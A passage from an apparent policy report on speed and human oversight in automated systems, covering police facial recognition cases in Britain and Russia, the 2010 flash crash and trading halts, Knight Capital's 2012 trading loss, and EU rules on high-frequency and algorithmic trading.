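The AI Act does not bind British police, and they distinguish three kinds of facial recognition. In live use, an officer looks at each alert before deciding whether to stop anyone. In retrospective use, staff compare stored images, typically with custody photographs. In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for that face on the spot. This is as fast as live use, but the officer picks out one person instead of scanning a crowd.

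London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts. The force counted ten of these as false, which is about one for every 300,000 faces scanned, or one in every 208 alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched were black.

Campaigners often cite a far worse figure from an earlier London pilot, which EDRi describes as only about 19% accurate. That figure comes from a 2019 academic study in which researchers could verify eight of 42 alerts as correct. It measures the share of alerts that were correct, so the comparable figure for 2025 would be over 99%. The older study counted a match as correct only if somebody had confirmed it, but that stricter standard can hardly explain the whole difference.

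Searches of stored images have also produced serious errors. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police used to search their national database, and its results became public in December 2025. At one setting, the software wrongly produced a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Police leaders had earlier ordered a stricter setting to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. These rates are not directly comparable with the London figures, because the live cameras search a much shorter list, but they show that less time pressure does not by itself make a recorded search safer.

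In February 2024, live cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who worked to keep young people away from knife crime. Officers kept him there for over twenty minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification. The match was fast, but the officers had enough time and information to correct it and gave it too much weight. Thompson later joined a High Court challenge to the force's policy on live recognition.

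The Court of Appeal had already considered live use in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case brought by a Cardiff man whose face the cameras had probably scanned. It found the force's use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to investigate properly whether the software was biased. The judges did not object to the speed of the matching. They accepted that the interference with the man's privacy was proportionate, and it counted in the force's favour that it deleted the data of people who did not match.

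The government has since chosen to expand live use. In August 2025 it announced ten more camera vans. In December it opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition, and in January 2026 it announced a plan to bring the national total to 50 vans.

### Glukhin v Russia

Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of his journey on Telegram and appear to have used facial recognition to identify him. A week after the protest, officers stopped him at a metro station, and he said they told him the metro's cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then roughly €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration.

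Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it to find him. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account anyway, because the Russian government did not explicitly deny it and the judges saw no other explanation for how quickly police had identified him.

The court held in 2023 that police had violated Glukhin's right to private life by using facial recognition both to identify him and to locate and arrest him. It held live use to a stricter standard, requiring the highest level of justification. Simon and colleagues note that the court also considered safeguards even more important for live recognition. But Glukhin had protested peacefully and committed only a minor offence, so neither use was close to justified, and the court did not need to decide how much worse the live search was.

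### Which harms came from speed

One way to separate the harms of live use from those of recorded use is to suppose that every match had reached the police a week late. Thompson would not have spent that evening trying to convince officers that he wasn't the man they wanted. They would have had to find that man, and might have noticed the mistake while looking. Thompson's case is the clearest example of harm from live use, though it would have ended within minutes if officers had checked his identification properly.

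A week's delay would have helped Glukhin much less. The police would have lost the chance to intercept him on the metro, but they could have gone to his home, and the court could still have fined him. The Hungarian marchers would have gained almost nothing, because their risk came from a law that made attendance an offence and from a search procedure without independent experts. If anything, a search after the march could identify more of them, since police could work through the footage for as long as the case lasted.

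In New Orleans, a delay would have removed the system's main benefit, because late alerts would have been useless for catching escaped prisoners. It would also have protected people on the watchlist from being stopped immediately. But they would still have been on a private list, and police could still have used a record of where they had been.

For a recorded search, the extra week may make no difference. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, mentions Randal Reid in its criticism of the New Orleans alerts, but the match that led to his arrest came from stored surveillance footage of a theft in Louisiana. Police in Georgia arrested him months after the theft, so investigators had plenty of time to check where he was that day. He spent six days in jail, although he said he had never been to Louisiana.

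## The 2010 flash crash and trading halts

The EU's rules on facial recognition single out the faster use of the technology, whereas a trading halt temporarily stops everyone in a market, no matter how fast they trade. The United States rewrote its rules on halts after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when prices on US markets collapsed and recovered in a little over half an hour.

The standard account of that day is a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes it in detail.

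### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

Investors were already worried about European government debt that day. By 2:30 pm in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders for the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It left the selling to a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The company had earlier spread a sale at least as large over five hours and done part of it by hand.

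The program mistakenly treated trading volume as a sign that there were enough buyers. For example, if the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had arrived.

During the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, at first bought about 3,300 more E-mini contracts than they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price fell by about 3%. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. In the last half-second the E-mini lost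 12.75 points, more than 1% of its value, with the last six of those points lost in five milliseconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

The fund's program kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast as before. Yet the price was going up. If the pause worked, it therefore did so by letting buyers return rather than by stopping the seller.

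### What a five-second pause can do

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, responded to the crash by calling for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order (Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*). In a five-second pause, a person might manage to read an alert, but could hardly work out why the price was falling and decide what to do.

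CME's safeguard paused trading for five seconds when the next trades would have moved the E-mini by more than six points. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that CME designed the pause to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale pushes the price down far enough to set off the next stop order. When few buyers are left, such a chain can run through all their orders before anyone has time to place new ones. Computers can do a lot in five seconds, which is a thousand times as long as the last six-point drop took.

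During the pause, traders could submit, change and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. Without new prices, nothing could set off more stop orders. Buyers' programs had time to place orders at the lower price, and these orders could build up instead of disappearing one by one. The exchange then matched the waiting orders in an auction at a single price, as it does at the start of each day, before returning to normal trading.

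The regulators accepted this explanation of the recovery, and it is plausible, but it rests on one event. The price had fallen so far below what most investors thought the shares were worth that buyers might have come back anyway, perhaps after a deeper fall.

The pause also covered only futures, and the trouble in individual shares got worse after it. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, leaving staff to decide whether to keep trading. They had to consider whether the prices were data errors, how much risk the firm could bear, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could handle only a few shares, while others stopped bidding.

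Each decision was cautious and sensible for the firm that made it, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and a few shares sold for a penny. Human review made this part of the crash worse because firms withdrew to think while the market stayed open. A common halt avoids that problem by making everyone stop trading at the same time.

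The exchanges cancelled trades priced more than 60% away from the earlier price and let the rest stand, so someone who had sold at 59% below it had to bear the loss. Being able to reverse actions usually makes a fast system safer, but during the crash, uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel gave traders another reason not to buy. If a firm bought a falling share and sold a related future to offset the risk, an exchange could cancel one trade and leave the firm exposed on the other.

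### The role of high-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade during regular hours from 3 to 6 May, which came from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these traded most often while keeping their holdings small. The 16 accounted for about 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

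The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They also kept trading in much the same way as the price fell. The researchers compared how these traders' holdings changed with prices, second by second, on the calm days and during the crash, and found no significant difference while prices were falling. That relationship did change for slower intermediaries.

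High-frequency traders do not seem to have caused the crash by suddenly changing their behavior, but they may have deepened it. Their sale of about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause coincided with a significant further drop. Their usual strategy also involved trading just before prices changed. On the days before the crash, they made about 34% of the purchases that accepted the best price on offer, but nearly 58% of the last such purchases before that price rose.

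The study cannot show whether slower trading would have made the crash milder. It describes how holdings and prices moved together, not whether one caused the other. Its records give times only to the nearest second, which is too coarse to show what happened during the final half-second of the fall.

The fund's program, by contrast, was reacting to figures up to a minute old, so its latency hardly mattered. It caused trouble because it sold at a high rate relative to the number of willing buyers and had no price at which it would stop. A price limit would have covered it, but a rule for traders with very short latency probably would not have.

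### How US halts work today

US exchanges introduced their first market-wide trading halts after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and several large trading firms, the halts were first triggered in October 1997, closing the market for the rest of the day after a fall of only about 7%. Exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10%.

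On the day of the flash crash, the Dow fell about 9%, less than the 10% needed to trigger a trading halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 pm and the big sale began at 2:32. The current rules date from 2012.

| Halt | What sets it off | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Index futures | The price moves a set distance within a set time | A few seconds |
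| Single share | The price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Five minutes |
| Whole market, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes |
| Whole market, level 2 | The S&P 500 falls 13% from the previous close, before 3:25 pm | 15 minutes |
| Whole market, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20% from the previous close, at any time | The rest of the day |

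For the market-wide halts, a central data system receives the value of the S&P 500 once a second and compares it with the previous day's close. If the index has fallen 7% (level 1), the system sends a message and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, as do the options exchanges. After 15 minutes, each share reopens through an auction. Level 1 and level 2 halts can each happen only once a day.

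CME staff join a conference call with the other exchanges and halt futures trading by hand when they hear that the index has crossed the threshold. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total during those delays. Since October 2020, CME has reopened index futures five minutes before share trading resumes, which gives investors a price to go by.

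The flash crash also led to a rule for single shares. In June 2010 exchanges began to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The pause came only after the bad trades had gone through, so regulators replaced it with price bands, which block trades at prices more than a set percentage above or below the share's average over the last five minutes. With a band of 5% and an average of $100, for example, nobody can sell the share for less than $95.

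If the lowest asking price falls to $95, the share enters a "limit state", in which trading can continue at $95 or above. If buyers fill all the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading isn't paused. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes and then reopens it by auction. The 15 seconds are mainly for computers to fill a brief gap in orders, while the five-minute pause gives people time to look for news about the company.

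### August 2015 and the trouble with reopening

The new rules had their first serious test on Monday 24 August 2015. Prices fell steeply at the opening, and by 9:35 am the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7.8%. The market-wide halt did not trigger because the official index never fell more than 5.2%. According to SEC staff, whose explanation is reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index was out of date. It used prices from each share's home exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Staff there handle part of the opening by hand on volatile days. For the companies that had not opened, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

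The staff were taking extra time over the opening, as one would want from human review, but the delay left the automatic halt without current data. It's hard to say whether a halt would have helped, since the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

The halts for single securities took effect 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* puts 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. That is an average of more than three halts each, so for many of these funds a five-minute pause did not restore an orderly market. Traders find it hard to price a fund when many of the shares it owns are not trading, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly even though Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

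The ICI, which represents investment funds, argued that the halts worked but the procedures for reopening trading failed. Exchanges had different rules for restarting trading, and one limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction, so some orders could not be matched. Fund companies had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than their own products, but later evidence supports the ICI's argument. By March 2020, two exchanges had begun extending auctions that would otherwise have hit their price limits. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that funds under this procedure were less likely to be halted again in the next half-hour than funds without it.

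### China and the pull of an approaching halt

China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The halt took effect on two of its first four days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities then abolished it. "It was clearly not a successful experiment," Hui Chen, a finance professor, told MIT Sloan. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined prices, volatility and traders' behaviour on the two days and also judged the halt unfavourably.

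One explanation is that people sell earlier when they expect a halt. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares can't reduce the risk while the market is closed. If the price is 1% above the threshold, selling now is safer than waiting. When many investors reason this way, their sales trigger the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that halts could increase price swings by making traders act sooner. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a fuller model in which volatility rises sharply and trading picks up as the price nears the halt threshold, making a halt more likely. They also report market data that fit these predictions. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the halt also tends to lower share prices.

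According to the abstract of the 2023 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt in their model leaves investors worse off overall if they trade mostly to share risk, but can leave them better off if they are mostly speculating irrationally.

The best real test in the United States came in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the market-wide halt took effect four times in eight trading days. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% without reaching the 7% that triggers a halt. On each of the four days with a halt, it fell beyond 7% after trading resumed but never reached the 13% that triggers a second halt, though it came within a percentage point on 16 March.

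This is only moderately convincing. The magnet effect concerns how fast people sell just before a halt, and price movements afterwards are weak evidence of that. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, so there was no approach to study. The group was also made up of exchanges and trading firms, and it was reviewing rules that the exchanges had written.

The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, tested the effect more directly with detailed trading records. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results for the same four days. Prices became more volatile immediately after the market reopened, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but investors bought more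 of the shares that had fallen most.

The distance between thresholds may explain the difference between China and the United States. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt would close the market for the day, which gave investors a strong reason to sell at once. American investors in 2020 had six points before the next halt, which would have lasted only 15 minutes. The US halts of 1997 also fit this explanation, since those thresholds were close together, the second one closed the market, and the exchanges later suspected that this had added to the selling. Nobody has tested the 20% threshold, which closes the US market for the day, so a magnet effect may still exist there.

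### What the triggers measure

All these halts respond to prices, but only some depend on how fast prices move. The futures pause and the single-share price bands compare the current price with very recent ones, so they catch sudden moves. The market-wide halt compares the index with the previous day's close, regardless of how long the fall took. On 18 March 2020 it stopped trading when the S&P 500 had fallen 7%, although the slide had lasted more than two hours and people had plenty of time to follow it.

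*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues for triggering halts at a set level of volatility rather than a set price. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. Investors can see a fixed price approaching and race to sell before the market reaches it, which is harder to do with a volatility threshold.

None of the triggers depends on how fast any particular trader acts, so exchanges can stop the market without first working out who is responsible. The regulators' report on the flash crash came out on 30 September 2010, almost five months after a pause that did not require anyone to know the cause. However, a halt stops everyone, including an investor who urgently needs cash and had nothing to do with the fall.

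A halt also doesn't fix what caused the selling. If a faulty program set it off, someone still has to find the program and switch it off, which is why regulators also require limits and kill switches at individual firms. If the cause is bad news, there may be nothing to fix. On 12 March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic, trading stopped for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 was down 7%. Many investors still wanted to sell after the halt, and the index ended the day down 9.5%.

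### Crypto markets without a common halt

On 10 October 2025, renewed trade tensions between the United States and China pushed S&P 500 futures down by more than 2.5%, according to CME Group's *S&P 500 Nasdaq futures fell on renewed trade tensions* (2025). That was far short of the 7% threshold. Cryptocurrency prices fell much harder, and exchanges liquidated traders' positions on a huge scale. Crypto trades around the clock on many separate exchanges, and no trading halt covers them all.

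Liquidation works much like a chain of stop orders. A trader with $1,000 can borrow enough to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the trader's own money, so the exchange automatically sells the Bitcoin shortly before that point to protect the loan. The sale lowers the price, which brings the next borrower closer to liquidation.

A halt after a 7% fall would leave this trader with $300 and 15 minutes to add more money. But the halt would have to cover every large exchange, because if only one stopped trading, the price would keep falling on the others while customers of the halted exchange couldn't sell. In Subrahmanyam's model, when traders expect a halt and move from a main market to a smaller one, prices become steadier in the main market and more volatile in the smaller one.

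The events of 10 October do not prove that a common halt would have helped. The stock market's own halt never took effect that day, so its smaller fall must have had other causes, and heavy borrowing probably explains much of the damage in crypto. The crypto exchange MEXC has written that a pause could give investors time to reassess their risks but might conflict with crypto's founding principles. A common halt would also be difficult to arrange. US stock exchanges all stop on the same signal from the same index, whereas crypto exchanges in different countries would first have to agree on a reference price and on who announces the halt.

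## Rules for high-frequency trading firms

A trading halt stops a whole market, but most rules on automated trading apply to individual firms. These rules matter most when one firm's software fails on an otherwise ordinary day. That happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In about 45 minutes, its software made millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

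### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The fullest account is the SEC's order settling the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. SMARS had an old function, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the original order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

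In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missing code.

When the first orders for the new program came in, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders with no counter to stop it. SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and would have to buy those shares later.

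People had several chances to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set up these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The installation had begun on 27 July, so a second technician checking it might have found the missing code days earlier.

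Once trading began, Knight had little time to detect the fault. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account also collected shares from other sources. Their monitoring tool did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

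Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The loss probably did not grow evenly, because Knight lost money on the positions it had accumulated, and a large position is harder to sell without pushing the price down. If the price moves in proportion to the amount sold, the loss grows with the square of the position, so half the position would cost a quarter as much. The table shows what an earlier stop would have saved under each assumption, if Knight had built up its positions at a steady pace.

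| SMARS stopped after | Loss at a constant rate | Saving | Loss if it grows with the square | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million | $454 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million | $91 million | $369 million |

Even someone who watched the positions grow for five minutes before disconnecting SMARS, without knowing what was wrong with it, would have prevented around 90% of the loss or more. The technicians' mistake was to try to find the fault before stopping the system.

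Some other investors bought or sold at distorted prices, since in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A market-wide halt would probably not have helped. Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, so the effects on prices would largely cancel out in an index.

### The US market access rule

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. Six months after the flash crash, it had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection, regardless of trading speed.

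A broker must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would put the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control over these checks, so customers cannot switch them off. It must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

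A pre-trade limit works at machine speed because a person makes the difficult decision beforehand. Managers can spend a week deciding how much the firm can afford to risk. The computer then only has to add up the orders and compare the total with that limit, which takes far less time than sending an order.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a limit that could block orders would have stopped SMARS in less than a second.

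A person approving each trade would have done much worse. Approving 4 million trades at five seconds each would take more than 5,500 hours. The approver would also have had little reason to refuse any of them, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. The trades were wrong only in total, which a computer can easily check but is hard to see when reviewing one order at a time.

For the same reason, a limit has to measure the right thing. Knight had a control that kept orders from trading at prices more than 9.5% worse than the best available when they arrived. That would not stop a program from trading endlessly at normal prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.

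The market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by August 2012. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls were good enough, after a review that mainly listed them and confirmed that they worked. The review did not cover what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

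The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The case is good evidence for automatic limits, but much weaker evidence that requiring them by law is enough. Knight lacked the limit because of slow decisions that people had plenty of time to review, and they missed the problem when they reviewed them.

### How the EU defines a high-frequency trader

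The EU goes further than the United States by giving some firms extra duties because they are fast. The definition is in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and it has three parts. In the text that the European Union (2025) consolidated in January 2025, a firm uses a high-frequency technique if:

- it uses infrastructure meant to minimise delays, such as placing its computers in or near the exchange's data centre;
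- its system decides on individual orders without human intervention; and
- it sends a high rate of messages during the day, which can be orders, quotes or cancellations.

A separate regulation defines a high rate as an average of at least two messages a second in one financial instrument, such as a single company's shares, or at least four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Only messages about frequently traded instruments count, and only when the firm is trading with its own money. After Brexit, the UK kept the two-message threshold in *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*.

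These numbers are low for a computer. Two messages a second over a trading day of eight and a half hours comes to 61,200. A firm could send 60,000 messages in one minute, or 1,000 a second, and stay below the threshold if it sent nothing else that day. The third part of the definition therefore measures how much a firm sends, not how quickly it reacts. Only the first part deals with latency, and it covers the equipment a firm uses without setting a limit in microseconds.

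Firms that use a high-frequency technique have two main duties. The first is to be licensed as an investment firm. Many firms that trade only with their own money are exempt from this requirement, but *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) removes the exemption for high-frequency firms. The second, under *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, is to keep accurate records of all their orders in time sequence, including cancelled ones. An investigator can use these records to reconstruct what happened in each fraction of a second, but they do not stop a faulty program while it is running.

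Markus Ferber, who led the European Parliament's work on MiFID II, welcomed the thresholds as a response to the 2010 flash crash, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU defines high frequency trading*. But the large sale that day came from a fund company, not a high-frequency trader. Knight also fits the category poorly, because its SMARS system, though fast, was handling customers' orders, and messages sent for customers do not count towards the thresholds.

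The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reconsidered the definition of high-frequency trading in its *Final report on algorithmic trading* (2021). It asked whether fixed message-rate thresholds still made sense as trading kept getting faster. About half of respondents were broadly satisfied with the definition. Many of the others wanted a narrower one, while a couple pointed out that a trading technique is no less risky when a firm uses it for clients. Some suggested measuring latency directly or adjusting the thresholds regularly, but others objected that firms need to know in advance which rules apply to them. ESMA kept the thresholds as they were. High-frequency firms accounted for around 60% of share trading on the EU venues it surveyed for 2018 and 2019, so the category covers much of the market despite its flaws.

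### Kill switches and five-second alerts

The EU's most important safety controls apply to every investment firm engaged in algorithmic trading, not only to high-frequency firms. Trading is algorithmic if a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details. ESMA still applied the main requirements of RTS 6 in guidance to national regulators in February 2026.

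RTS 6 requires a kill switch ("kill functionality" in the text). A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unfilled orders at trading venues. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

Cancelling unfilled orders does not reverse completed trades, and it may not stop the algorithm from sending new ones. At Knight, cancelling the unfilled orders at 9:40 would have achieved little if SMARS had replaced them a moment later. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market and for managing the positions it leaves.

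RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk control team to monitor a firm's algorithms in real time. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000, which the firm could easily have survived. But RTS 6 sets no fixed deadline for people to respond to the alert, only that they act "as soon as possible". Knight's managers noticed the problem quickly and still took most of an hour to end it, so the time people take to respond matters far more than the delay before the alert.

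Pre-trade limits are meant to work without waiting for a person to act. RTS 6 requires limits on price, order value, order volume and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that counts how many times an algorithm has repeated the same strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This combination of automatic control and human review is useful because the algorithm can run at full speed while it behaves normally, and once it has stopped trading, the staff member can take as long as necessary to decide whether to restart it.

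A limit is much weaker if a trader can override it. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Citigroup's systems blocked part of the order, but the trader overrode a pop-up that contained 711 warnings and showed only the first 18 unless he scrolled. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order, and share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed.

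After that crash, European regulators jointly examined firms' pre-trade limits and found that most firms had them but often managed them inconsistently. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which resulted from that work, distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones as well. A trader should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order, and changing the limit requires a review that involves the risk and compliance teams. Firms should also check the running total of child orders against the original order, the check that SMARS lacked.

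MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as having "limited or no human intervention", so a firm could claim to fall outside the definition because a trader approves every order. ESMA says in its guidance that approval makes no difference if a computer has already chosen the price, timing or size. This seems right, because an approver would have learned little from looking at Knight's orders one by one. But the guidance is not binding, and a court could read the definition differently.

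### Slowing down the exchange

Some economists and exchanges want to slow the market itself. Their main concern is the race between fast traders to act on the same public news. Suppose a dealer in New York offers to sell shares in a fund at $100.00. The price of a related future in Chicago then jumps, so that the fund is now worth $100.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. All ten send their messages at almost the same moment, but the exchange handles messages one at a time. If each message is equally likely to arrive first, the dealer loses five cents a share nine times out of ten. Dealers cover these losses by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

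IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through a 38-mile coil of cable. It updates certain orders already on the exchange without delay, so their prices can change before a faster trader reaches them. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 because it considered the delay too short to matter under its rules on access to prices.

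Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a larger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders and match them at a single price in regular auctions, for example every tenth of a second, instead of trading continuously. Being slightly faster would then help only if news arrived just before an auction closed. With a head start of 100 microseconds and an auction every 100,000 microseconds, that would happen about one time in a thousand. Even then, firms that wanted the same shares would have to compete on price.

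They supported the proposal with data on the S&P 500 future in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When the two prices moved apart, the typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders had spent heavily on speed, which shortened these opportunities but hardly changed the profit from each one.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used the London Stock Exchange's records of all messages over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, because ordinary market data show only the winner of a race. A typical large company's shares had about one race a minute, and the most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80%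 of the wins and losses.

Each race was worth only about half the smallest permitted price change. But the researchers estimated that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs from this source by 17%, and that the races were worth around $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. The London figures are strong because they come from complete records, but the worldwide figure is much rougher because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London in those 43 days.

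Critics object that delays can make it harder to trade, because a price an investor sees may be gone by the time the order gets through. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues, in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), studied a Canadian exchange that delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds but let some dealers' orders skip the delay. The dealers on that exchange benefited, but trading conditions in the market as a whole got worse. Delays that favour one side may also be unfair. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by the exchange Cboe EDGA to delay only traders who accept existing offers, because the exchange had not shown that the plan would avoid unfair discrimination.

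Traders can also avoid a slower exchange by using another one. Holding an auction every tenth of a second is of limited use if the same shares trade continuously elsewhere, and an exchange may lose customers if it is the only one to switch to auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders in batches every five seconds, moved to continuous trading in 2020.

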